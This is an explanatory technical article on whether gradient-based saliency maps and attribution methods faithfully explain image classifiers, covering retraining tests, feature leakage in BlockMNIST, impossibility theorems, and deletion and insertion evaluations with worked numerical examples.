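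The assumption is weakest where a saliency map would be most useful. Suppose a classifier recognises cartons only by the watermark, and a map marks the watermark perfectly. A new network trained with every watermark blanked out learns to recognise the boxes instead and does almost as well, so ROAR gives the perfect map a bad score. Shah and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which every pixel is positive for one class and negative for the other. Any handful of pixels is enough to tell the classes apart, so DiffROAR is zero for every ranking, even if the original network uses only one pixel.

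Retraining measures where the images contain information about the label, so the results are strong evidence against the claim that large gradients mark discriminative features in photographs, but weaker evidence about what the original network relied on. Shah and colleagues studied that more directly by making images in which only one part could help predict the label.

### A digit and a meaningless square

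Each image in the BlockMNIST data set has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square crossed by lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is in the top block in half of the images and in the bottom block in the rest.

Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. When the team blacked out the block with the square, the predicted class stayed the same for almost every image. A correct map should therefore mark only the digit. The gradients of the ordinary networks, a small fully connected one and a ResNet-18, marked both blocks. Those of the adversarially trained networks marked only the digit.

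Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinary gradient marks every place where a digit could have appeared, including places where it appears only in other images. They call this feature leakage. To test the idea, they made a second version of the data in which the digit is always at the top. On this version, the ordinary networks' gradients marked the digit and left the square dark. Fixing the digit's position shouldn't have helped if the gradients were simply too noisy to separate a digit from a square. The result held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits together.

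A derivative measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed, which helps explain leakage. If a few strokes of a "1" appeared in the lower block, the score for "1" would probably rise, so the pixels there have large derivatives. The black pixel in the four-pixel example has the largest derivative for the same reason. Shah and colleagues agree that this seems natural in hindsight, but warn that a reader will assume the bright square mattered.

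Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion also marked the square when the digit's position varied. The occlusion result is surprising because occlusion doesn't use derivatives. It suggests that covering the square changed the class score somewhat, though rarely enough to change the predicted class. The claim that the network ignores the square is therefore true of its decisions but perhaps less true of its scores.

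Another weakness of data sets with a known answer is that a network may ignore some of the features its designers expected it to use. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge, either of which was enough to identify the class. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when shown only the objects near the edge, but it could only guess when shown only those in the centre. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand. BlockMNIST has less of this problem, because the digit is the only clue to the class and a network with 99.99% accuracy must use it. But the network might use only part of the digit, such as the empty middle of a 0, so BlockMNIST can be used to test whether a map marks the right block, but not whether it marks the right strokes.

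### Why leakage happens in a simple network

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the problem. An input can be a row of ten numbers, where one of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining nine are zero. The theorem also allows a small amount of noise in the input. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, in the limit of infinitely many units.

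An earlier result by Chizat and Bach describes where training leads in this limit. If it converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which makes the score of the worst-classified input as good as possible for a fixed total size of the weights. Apart from a constant factor, Shah and colleagues' solution is

f(x) = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), where s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Inputs of the first class have s = 1 and score 2, and inputs of the second class have s = −1 and score −2. The function depends on the first five numbers only through their sum, so its derivatives with respect to those five are always equal. For an input whose third number is 1, the gradient is proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). It is correctly zero at the five positions that never matter, but it doesn't distinguish the one position that matters for this input from the other four.

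The main step of the proof shows why the best classifier adds the positions up. If a hidden unit has two unequal weights among the first five, replacing both with their average doesn't lower the unit's average contribution to the correct score, because the signal appears equally often in each position. But it reduces the sum of the squared weights, which leaves room to scale the unit up, so equal weights are best. The two units in the formula also give every input the same margin, and a criterion from Chizat and Bach's work confirms that this network has the largest possible margin.

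The theorem shows only that a max-margin classifier with this property exists, and it applies to very wide networks that have converged. But trained networks with 10,000 hidden units also had equal derivatives in all five positions.

In this toy problem, multiplying the gradient by the input fixes the leak, and so does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. Both give zero everywhere except at the third number, because the unused positions in the input are zero. In BlockMNIST, the other block contains a drawn square whose pixels are not zero, so multiplying by the input doesn't remove the gradient there.

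### Adding the same amount to every class score

A different objection needs only algebra. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class i) = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged for every image. The factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of the softmax, so it cancels. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

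Take an image with two pixels, both equal to 1, and two classes. The shifted network adds g(x) = 5x₂ to both scores.

| | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra score | 3x₁ = 3 | 3x₁ + 5x₂ = 8 |
| Horse score | x₁ = 1 | x₁ + 5x₂ = 6 |
| Probability of zebra | 88% | 88% |
| Gradient of the zebra score | (3, 0) | (3, 5) |
| Gradient of the zebra score minus the horse score | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
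| Gradient of the zebra probability | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |

The two networks classify every image identically, and neither uses the second pixel to tell zebras from horses. Yet the second pixel is the brightest in the shifted network's map of the zebra score. The same trick works on full-sized networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. The alteration strongly distorted heatmaps computed from the network's scores but did not change those computed from its probabilities.

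As the last two rows of the table show, g drops out of the gradient of the probability and of the gradient of the difference between two scores, so anyone who wants to explain the decision can use either one. This fully answers the algebraic argument. The difference between scores is usually the better choice, because maps of a probability fade when the network is confident. However, it requires choosing a comparison class, and the map for "zebra rather than horse" may differ from the one for "zebra rather than fire engine".

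The reply doesn't justify the original assumption, however, because Srinivas and Fleuret show that gradients remain easy to manipulate even after the shift is removed. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, depends only on the probabilities. Adding a fast ripple such as 0.001·sin(10,000·x₂) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the derivative for that pixel by 10. Averaging signed gradients over noisy copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad, would remove a ripple this fast, so the example is a stronger argument against single-point gradients than against all gradient maps.

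Shah and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence because nobody had tampered with their networks. They repeated DiffROAR with gradients of the loss, which a shared shift can't affect. The result was still negative for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 when k was below 30%, so the poor rankings in those networks must have another cause. The shift is mainly a danger when someone has deliberately altered a network or when training happens to leave a large shared term in the scores.

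### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training looks for the most harmful small change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the changed image correctly. If the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, the loss rises by approximately

ε · Σ |∂loss/∂xᵢ|

Every non-zero derivative gives the attacker something to exploit, so training pushes the network to get rid of those it can do without.

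The ten-number problem illustrates this. Suppose the third number is 1 and the attacker may change each number by 0.35. Lowering all of the first five takes their sum from 1 to −0.75, and the network that adds them up gets the class wrong. A safer network gives each position its own pair of units with a threshold:

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)], for i from 1 to 5

Under the same attack, the third position contributes 0.95 and each of the other four contributes −0.05, so the score is 0.75 and the network classifies the input correctly. On the original input, only the third position has crossed its threshold, so only that position has a non-zero derivative.

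Shah and colleagues prove this last statement about the gradient, but they only conjecture that adversarial training leads to this network when the attack size is close to 0.5. Their exact threshold can't be right for five positions, because an attack of 0.49 would push the score down to −1.35. A network with a threshold of one half would withstand that attack and have the same kind of gradient, so the general idea could still be right. In their experiment with attacks of 0.35, the trained network's gradients clearly marked the right position.

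Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, have since proved a more general result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They study a close variant of adversarial training. As the amount of data and the width of the network grow, and ε and the penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier f that makes the fewest possible errors in the sense of the training loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

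average of Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ| over the data + α · (complexity of f)

Here α is the ratio of the weight penalty to ε. Penalties on a sum of absolute values tend to set many terms to exactly zero, which explains why the maps of these networks are sparse, with a few bright pixels on a dark background. In experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training against stronger attacks also gave sparser gradients.

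A sparse map can still mark the wrong pixels, and the theorem doesn't address faithfulness. Some evidence also suggests that sparsity is not the main reason for the better DiffROAR results. When Lunk and colleagues limited the overall (Euclidean) size of the attacker's change instead of the change to each pixel, training no longer made the gradients sparser. Shah and colleagues also used attacks limited this way, and their networks still passed DiffROAR and had gradients that marked only the digit in BlockMNIST. The two teams used different networks and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

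Srinivas and Fleuret offer another explanation, that gradients look meaningful when the network's scores reflect the statistics of natural images. A class score can be read as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, a measure of how typical an image is of the class. They trained one network to make this density fit the data better, one to make it fit worse, and one with a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels ranked lowest by each network's gradients and measured how much accuracy remained. The gradients of the first and third networks did best, and those of the second did worst.

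In a further test, they used all these gradients to choose unimportant pixels for a single ordinary network. Gradients from the first and third networks did this better than the ordinary network's own. So a map computed from one network can score well as an explanation of another, presumably because it marks what is informative in the photograph. This may partly explain why adversarially trained networks score well.

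More recent measurements also suggest that the gain from adversarial training depends on the test. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* uses a deletion test without retraining to compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For the plain gradient, adversarial training changed the faithfulness score from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 0.13 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The score for Integrated Gradients rose more, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. However, adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered ImageNette photographs, from 96.3% to 70.8%.

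In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that the map made them trust the classification rose from 2.02 for ordinary networks to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones, although the measured faithfulness of this kind of map on those two data sets hardly changed.

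## What attribution scores cannot tell you, as proved

Integrated Gradients credits saturated features that the plain gradient misses, because it divides up the difference in score between an image and a baseline. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that divide up the score difference this way can't guarantee an answer to some very simple questions about how a network behaves near an image. The theorem also covers SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be switched on.

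### Reading an attribution as a test

Suppose an engineer has the attribution for one feature of a photograph, such as the brightness of a patch. She wants to know whether the class score rises or falls as the patch gets slightly brighter, or whether it responds to the patch at all. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The engineer specifies two ways the network might behave within a fixed distance of the image, then uses a rule to choose between them based on the attribution. For example, she might conclude that the network ignores the patch if the attribution is near zero. Their theorem covers any such rule, including randomized ones.

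Sensitivity and specificity measure how good a rule is. If the question is whether the score responds to the patch, sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers "yes" when the score does respond, and specificity is the probability that it answers "no" when the score does not. Each is the lowest such probability over all the functions the network might be computing. (Sensitivity here is the statistical term and is unrelated to derivatives.)

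Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Guessing always gives a sum of 1, so a rule is only worth having if its sum is higher. The theorem states that for any attribution method that is complete and linear, under two assumptions, every rule satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

### What the theorem requires

For Integrated Gradients, completeness means the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′). SHAP usually compares the image with a collection of inputs, and its attributions add up to S(x) minus the average score over that collection.

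Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of their separate attributions. The proof needs this for scores in which each feature has its own term:

S(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

When a score is a sum of terms gᵢ(xᵢ), one for each feature, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a single baseline x′ both give feature i the change in its term, gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(xᵢ′). The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

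The assumptions are that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the engineer is asking about, and that the set of possible networks includes enough piecewise linear functions, whose graphs are made of straight segments. ReLU networks compute functions of this kind.

### Three functions with one attribution

The core of the proof fits in one dimension. Let x be the brightness of the patch, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 0.6 in the photograph. The engineer's question is about the range from 0.5 to 0.7. Here are three scores that a network with two ReLUs could compute:

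- rising: 3x + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)
- flat: 4x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)
- falling: 5x − 10·ReLU(x − 0.5)

| Function | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.7 | Attribution at 0.6 | Gradient at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Flat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Falling | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −5 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to be S(0.6) − S(0) = 2. For the falling function, Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 5 over the first five-sixths of the path and −5 over the last sixth, which gives 3.33, then multiplies this average by 0.6 to get 2.

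A rule for telling "rising" from "falling" therefore receives the same input in both cases. If it answers "rising" with probability p, it is right about the rising function with probability p and about the falling one with probability 1 − p. Its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p, so they add up to at most 1. The general proof constructs functions like these for any two behaviours the engineer wants to tell apart.

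The same construction can produce any attribution, not just 2, because the slope between 0 and 0.5 can be anything. A function that climbs at a slope of 20 up to 0.5 and then stays flat has an attribution of 10, even though small changes to the patch don't affect the score. One that falls at a slope of −1 up to 0.5 and then climbs at a slope of 5 has an attribution of zero, even though the score responds strongly to small changes.

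This also explains the assumption about the baseline. If the baseline were 0.55, inside the range in question, the three attributions would be 0.25, 0 and −0.25, and their signs would give the right answer. But a patch at 0.55 looks almost the same as one at 0.6, so it represents the absence of a feature poorly.

The other pixels don't help either. If the score is a sum of separate terms, an adversary can replace one feature's rising term with the falling term, and by linearity the rest of the map doesn't change. Switching to another method with the same properties probably won't help, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

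The attribution of 2 is still correct, because the score is two points higher at 0.6 than at 0. An engineer can use it to see how the score changes when the patch goes black, at least if each feature has its own term, but she would be wrong to use it to predict the effect of small changes.

### How far the plain gradient escapes

The gradients in the last column distinguish the three functions. For an infinitesimal change, the gradient is by definition the answer to the engineer's question, and Bilodeau and colleagues confirm that it works in this case.

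Her question was about a change of 0.1, though. Suppose a function has a score of 2 at 0.6 and falls at a slope of −5 from 0.5 to 0.7, except between 0.599 and 0.601, where it rises at a slope of 5. The gradient at the image is 5, which predicts a score of 2.5 at 0.7, but the actual score there is 1.51. A rich enough set of functions contains cases like this for any change that isn't infinitesimal, however small.

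### Do trained networks behave like this?

One objection is that these functions are contrived. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every function in the set, but an engineer has one network, trained on real data. Training may well add structure that makes attributions more useful.

Ordinary trained networks can still produce misleading attributions. In the BlockMNIST experiments of Shah and colleagues, Integrated Gradients highlighted the meaningless square, although blacking it out rarely changed the predicted class. Anyone relying on the map would have wrongly concluded that the network's decision depended on the square.

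That evidence comes from one artificial data set, though. In the husky and wolf experiment, plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps helped people predict a classifier's output. Neither method is complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the result shows that a map can be informative about a particular trained network.

The theorem is also limited to particular questions about how the output changes over some distance, answered from the attribution alone. It doesn't contradict the discovery of the source tag on the horse photographs. The maps needed no guarantee to be useful there, because they only had to suggest where to look, and the answer came from edited photographs.

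### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For the three functions above, two extra runs, at 0.5 and 0.7, are enough. The scores are 1.5 and 2.5 for the rising function, 2 and 2 for the flat one, and 2.5 and 1.5 for the falling one.

Computing more attributions would also work, but only because the baseline score is zero, which makes the attributions at 0.5 and 0.7 equal to the scores at those points. The engineer could have computed those scores without an attribution method.

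The drawback is that testing how several features act together can take a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of features. Trying every combination of just two values per pixel takes 1,024 runs for 10 pixels and over a million for 20. This is infeasible for a photograph with 50,000 pixels, unless the engineer changes a whole region at once and counts it as one feature, as researchers did when they stamped a watermark on photographs.

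If the score can change arbitrarily fast, an engineer who queries the network at two points can't infer the score between them, just as she can't infer it on either side of a point from the gradient there. But with queries, she can choose to test the change she cares about.

### What the user already knows

A rule in the theorem uses only the attribution, whereas a real user may also know something about the network. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how much difference this knowledge makes in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the set of functions the model might be, given what the user knows, and keep those that match the model's output at one input. They then narrow this set to the functions that would also produce the same explanation, and call the explanation informative if the narrowed set is strictly less complex. They measure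 a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels.

If the user knows that the model is linear, its output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. But if she knows only that it is differentiable and bounded, the gradient gives her no information about how the model behaves away from the input, because any such function can be changed in a tiny region around the input to have any gradient there, without affecting its values elsewhere.

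Günther and colleagues expected a limit on the steepness of the function to be enough to fix this, but it isn't. There also has to be a limit on how fast the gradient changes. In the one-feature example, suppose the user knows that the slope can't change by more than 20 per unit of brightness. The gradient of 5 predicts a score of 2.5 at 0.7, and the error is at most

20 · 0.1² / 2 = 0.1.

Such a limit can also make the attribution reliable. An attribution of 2 means that the slope between 0 and 0.6 averages 3.33. If the slope can't change by more than 10 per unit, it must be at least 3.33 − 10 · 0.3 = 0.33 at the image. This rules out the flat and falling functions, so the positive sign can be trusted. A limit on steepness alone would not have helped, since all three functions have slopes between −5 and 5.

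So the objection that users have other knowledge is correct in principle, but only some kinds of knowledge help. An ordinary ReLU network doesn't strictly meet the condition that its slope change at a limited rate, because the slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. In the SmoothGrad experiments, noise too faint to see made the derivatives vary widely, which suggests that even an approximate limit would often be too loose to be useful. Adversarially trained networks have more readable gradients, which fits the theory of Günther and colleagues, but the theory's formal results concern tabular data and leave images to future work. Its standard for an informative explanation is also low, since any reduction in complexity counts, whether or not it answers the user's question.

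Another suggested option is for the developer to certify, along with the explanation, that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the input. The explanation then becomes informative even when the user knows only that the function's steepness is limited.

### When equally good models disagree

A newer impossibility result is about a different problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens to a ranking of features when someone trains the model again. They prove that if features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can have all of the following properties:

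- faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more
- stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce
- complete: it decides the order of every pair of features

"Complete" here has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the score.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every training image. One training run produces the score 3x₁ + x₂ and another produces x₁ + 3x₂. Both scores equal four times the shared value on every image in the data, so the two models are equally accurate. A faithful ranking puts pixel 1 first for the first model and pixel 2 first for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it is wrong about one of them unless it leaves the order of the two pixels undecided.

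The general proof is hardly longer and assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, one model in the set relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the data about equally well. They also checked the proof by computer.

Correlation between two features isn't enough to make their ranking flip from one model to another. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models made of decision trees on measurements of cell nuclei from a breast cancer data set, and ranked the measurements with SHAP. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important.

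Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 37% had a flip rate above 10%. Part of this came from using different training and test data for each model, and the share fell to 23% when both were held fixed. For small neural networks, the share was 87%. Random sampling in the SHAP calculation doesn't explain that figure, since repeating the calculation on a single network made only 11% of pairs unstable.

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, but one test used small images of the digits 0 and 1. In that test, the ranking was unstable for 572 of the 2,016 pairs of pixels. Many of those pixels had almost no importance, so some of the flips in ranking don't matter much. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also strongly correlated, so a ranking of single pixels probably faces the same difficulty.

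Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of many retrained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. This is useful for learning which features matter to models of this type in general, but it is the wrong method for an engineer who has to explain one particular network, because the average may show reliance on features that her network doesn't use.

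Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attribution methods that are complete and linear can give different functions the same attribution, so the attribution can't identify how one network behaves. Collinearity is a different case, in which two networks receive different attributions and each attribution can be correct for its own network. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

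Breaking the correlation removes the second difficulty. In the two-pixel example, raising pixel 1 by 0.1 while holding pixel 2 fixed adds 0.3 to one model's score and 0.1 to the other's. No training image could have shown this difference, because the two pixels always changed together.

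## Testing a map by changing the image

An analyst who can run a network can test a saliency map by changing pixels in the image and measuring the effect on the class score. If the map is right, changing its top-ranked pixels should affect the score more than changing others. This tests whether the network depends on the marked pixels, which randomizing the weights cannot do because it only tests whether the map depends on the network. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, ran both checks because they catch different ways a map can mislead.

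### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced deletion and insertion, the tests that Schinagl and colleagues used on vision transformers, in *RISE* (2018). Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a fill, such as black or a blurred copy of the photograph.
3. Run the network and record the probability of the class that the map explains.
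4. Do the same with the next few per cent, and continue until none of the original is left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

Insertion starts with only the fill and restores the original pixels in the same order. A good ranking gives a small area under the score curve for deletion and a large one for insertion.

The table shows both tests on the four-pixel image (1, 1, 1, 0), with black as the fill and the class score instead of the probability. Deleting pixel 1 or pixel 2 alone leaves the score at 4, but deleting both cuts it to 1. Deleting pixel 3 lowers the score by one point, and deleting pixel 4 changes nothing because it is already black.

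| Order of pixels | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (Integrated Gradients, black baseline) | 4, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 0, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.00 |
| 4, 3, 1, 2 (plain gradient) | 4, 4, 3, 3, 0 | 3.00 | 0, 0, 1, 4, 4 | 1.75 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 4, 4, 3, 0, 0 | 2.25 | 0, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.25 |
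| Average over all orders | 4, 3.75, 3, 1.75, 0 | 2.63 | 0, 1.75, 3, 3.75, 4 | 2.63 |

Integrated Gradients gives the best possible order for deletion, and the plain gradient does worse than chance on both tests. The third order is the best for insertion because it restores one copy of the repeated feature and then moves on to something new, whereas deletion scores are better when both copies are removed straight away. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes a similar trade-off for photographs, where maps that sharply mark a few regions do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It treats deletion as the better test because the altered images stay closer to the original for longer.

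Deleting the pixels one at a time would give the map (0, 0, 1, 0). Pixels 1 and 2 both look irrelevant because deleting either one doesn't change the output while the other remains. Single-pixel interventions miss this kind of redundant evidence. A photograph has too many combinations of pixels to test them all, so the experimenter has to guess what the network treats as one thing and choose a unit to change, such as a patch, an object or every copy of a feature.

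### Comparing with a random order

The deletion curve falls for any ranking of the pixels, because the whole image is eventually deleted. A small area under the curve therefore means little unless the analyst compares it with the area for a random order. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) makes this comparison for networks that recognise handwriting, and counts a map as correct when its curve falls faster than the random one.

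The random order also helps check the test itself. Its expected area is the same for deletion and insertion when the images and fill are the same (last row of the table), because an image with a random 30% of its pixels deleted is the same kind of image as one with a random 70% restored. In the breast scan study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, for example, the two random areas were 0.512 and 0.505.

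A plant-disease classifier shows how much the control can matter. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise healthy and diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd plants photographed against a uniform background. The network classified 99.52% of the test images correctly. Its Grad-CAM maps marked diseased leaf tissue and passed the randomization check, becoming nearly uniform when the team randomized the last parts of the network. The team then ran deletion and insertion on Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++.

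| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |

Deleting the pixels that the maps ranked highest lowered the probability more slowly than deleting pixels at random. Mandal and his co-authors explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the evidence is spread across it, so deleting a compact region can leave most of the informative texture in place.

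This could explain even a result worse than chance. Suppose ten equal patches of diseased tissue fill the picture, any one of them is enough for the diagnosis, and a patch stays recognisable until half its pixels are gone. Deleting pixels at random makes all ten patches unrecognisable once about 50% of the pixels are gone. If a map ranks the pixels one patch after another, deleting them in that order leaves a recognisable patch until 95% are gone. The map then scores much worse than random deletion, even though everything it marks is real evidence.

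However, the network may have failed on the randomly deleted images because they were speckled rather than because they had lost evidence it needed. When the team degraded whole photographs at five strengths, blur lowered the network's accuracy by an average of 9.18 percentage points and noise lowered it by 36.20. Random deletion resembles noise because it scatters altered pixels all over the leaf, while deletion by Grad-CAM alters a smooth area.

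The random areas of 0.225 and 0.902 are also much too far apart to be due to chance. The paper describes a blurred baseline for both tests, but the tests must have differed somehow, perhaps in the fill.

Mandal and colleagues consider two measures more informative for these images, insertion and the drop in the network's confidence when the map masks the input. They write that the maps do better than the random control on both, but the lead on insertion is at most 0.03, and they give no control result for the confidence drop. A better control would delete random compact blocks about as large as the areas Grad-CAM marks. Without it, we can't tell whether the network relies on the marked tissue more than on the rest of the leaf.

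### What to put in place of the deleted pixels

Deleting a pixel means replacing its value, and the usual replacements produce images unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall for that reason alone, as the retraining experiments with ROAR showed for pixels blanked at random. Recent studies use different replacements. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the average value of each colour channel, and *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses noise computed separately for each image. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses a heavily blurred copy of the image and replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time. Blurring keeps the image closer to a photograph but removes less, because the colours and large shapes remain.

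The second problem with a fixed fill is that the shape of the hole remains visible. If a map marks a bird precisely, the grey patch that replaces the bird still has its outline. Rong and colleagues measured this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) by training a network to predict the class from the masks alone, without pixel values. The masks held almost as much information about the class as the filled images did. Networks retrained for ROAR could therefore have learned to predict the class from the holes.

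The ROAD test estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours by linear interpolation and adds a little noise, which makes the hole hard to detect. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this works only for images, where neighbouring values resemble each other. Interpolation also can't create detail, so a large hole becomes a smooth blur.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, fill the hole with a generative model, which paints in something plausible given the rest of the picture. What they want to know is

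P(class | visible part) = average of P(class | visible part and filling) over all plausible fillings.

Chang and colleagues computed maps by searching for a small region that preserves the class score when a generative model fills in everything else. Maps made with a strong generative model had the smallest share of their marked area outside the box around the object. As in the ImageNet localisation contest, this is better evidence that the maps are plausible than that they are faithful. Chang and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 1,533 photographs, using the generative model to fill in the deleted pixels. With their maps, it took the fewest deleted pixels to lower the score by a given amount. They acknowledge that maps made with the same generative model as the test may have an advantage. But maps made with a different generative model, or with the average of the surrounding pixels,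 still beat those made with blur or noise.

Realistic filling can make an important feature look unimportant, though. Lapuschkin's classifier recognised boats by the water. If an analyst deletes some of the water, a good generative model will paint it back in, because water usually surrounds boats. The classifier's score then hardly changes, so the water seems not to matter. To test the water, the analyst has to replace it with something to which the generative model assigns a low probability, such as dry land.

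In a vision transformer, the analyst can mask attention to the deleted patches instead of filling them, so that the network takes no information from those patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared this with three fixed fills on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. The black and white fills were outside the test scans' brightness range, and the third fill was the darkest value in each scan. The table shows deletion areas, where lower is better.

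| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All three methods are clearly better than chance with attention masking, but a researcher who used the black fill would conclude that none is much better. Most of the difference comes from the random order, whose area rises from 0.355 with the black fill to 0.512 with attention masking, while the areas for the maps change fairly little. Scattered black patches seem to have disrupted the network's predictions wherever they fell. The best method also changes with the fill, but Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are so close that this means little. The network was right on only 57% of the test scans,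 so a more accurate one might give different results.

### Regions that are enough and regions that are needed

Deletion and insertion test an existing ranking. A stricter approach searches for a region that has a specified effect on the label. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that gives the same label as the whole image when a fill covers everything else. The set is minimal if no smaller part of it also gives that label.

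Finding such a set exactly is computationally infeasible, so their program, ReX, approximates one:

1. Divide the image into four random rectangles, and run the network with every combination of them visible.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility. A rectangle that is enough by itself gets 1, and two that are enough only together get 0.5 each.
3. Divide the rectangles with high responsibility again. If two are needed together, keep one visible while dividing the other.
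4. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat with 20 random starting divisions, and average the responsibility of each pixel.
6. Starting with a fully covered image, reveal pixels from the highest responsibility down until the original label returns.

In one photograph of a bus, the area around the rear tyre was enough for ResNet-50 to classify the image as a bus. The last step works with any ranking, so Chockler and her co-authors also applied it to other methods. The table shows the averages for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They divided each probability by the probability for the whole image, so an insertion area can exceed 1 when part of an image gets a higher probability. GradientSHAP is a gradient-based approximation of SHAP.

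| Method | Share of image needed for the label | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 0.18 |

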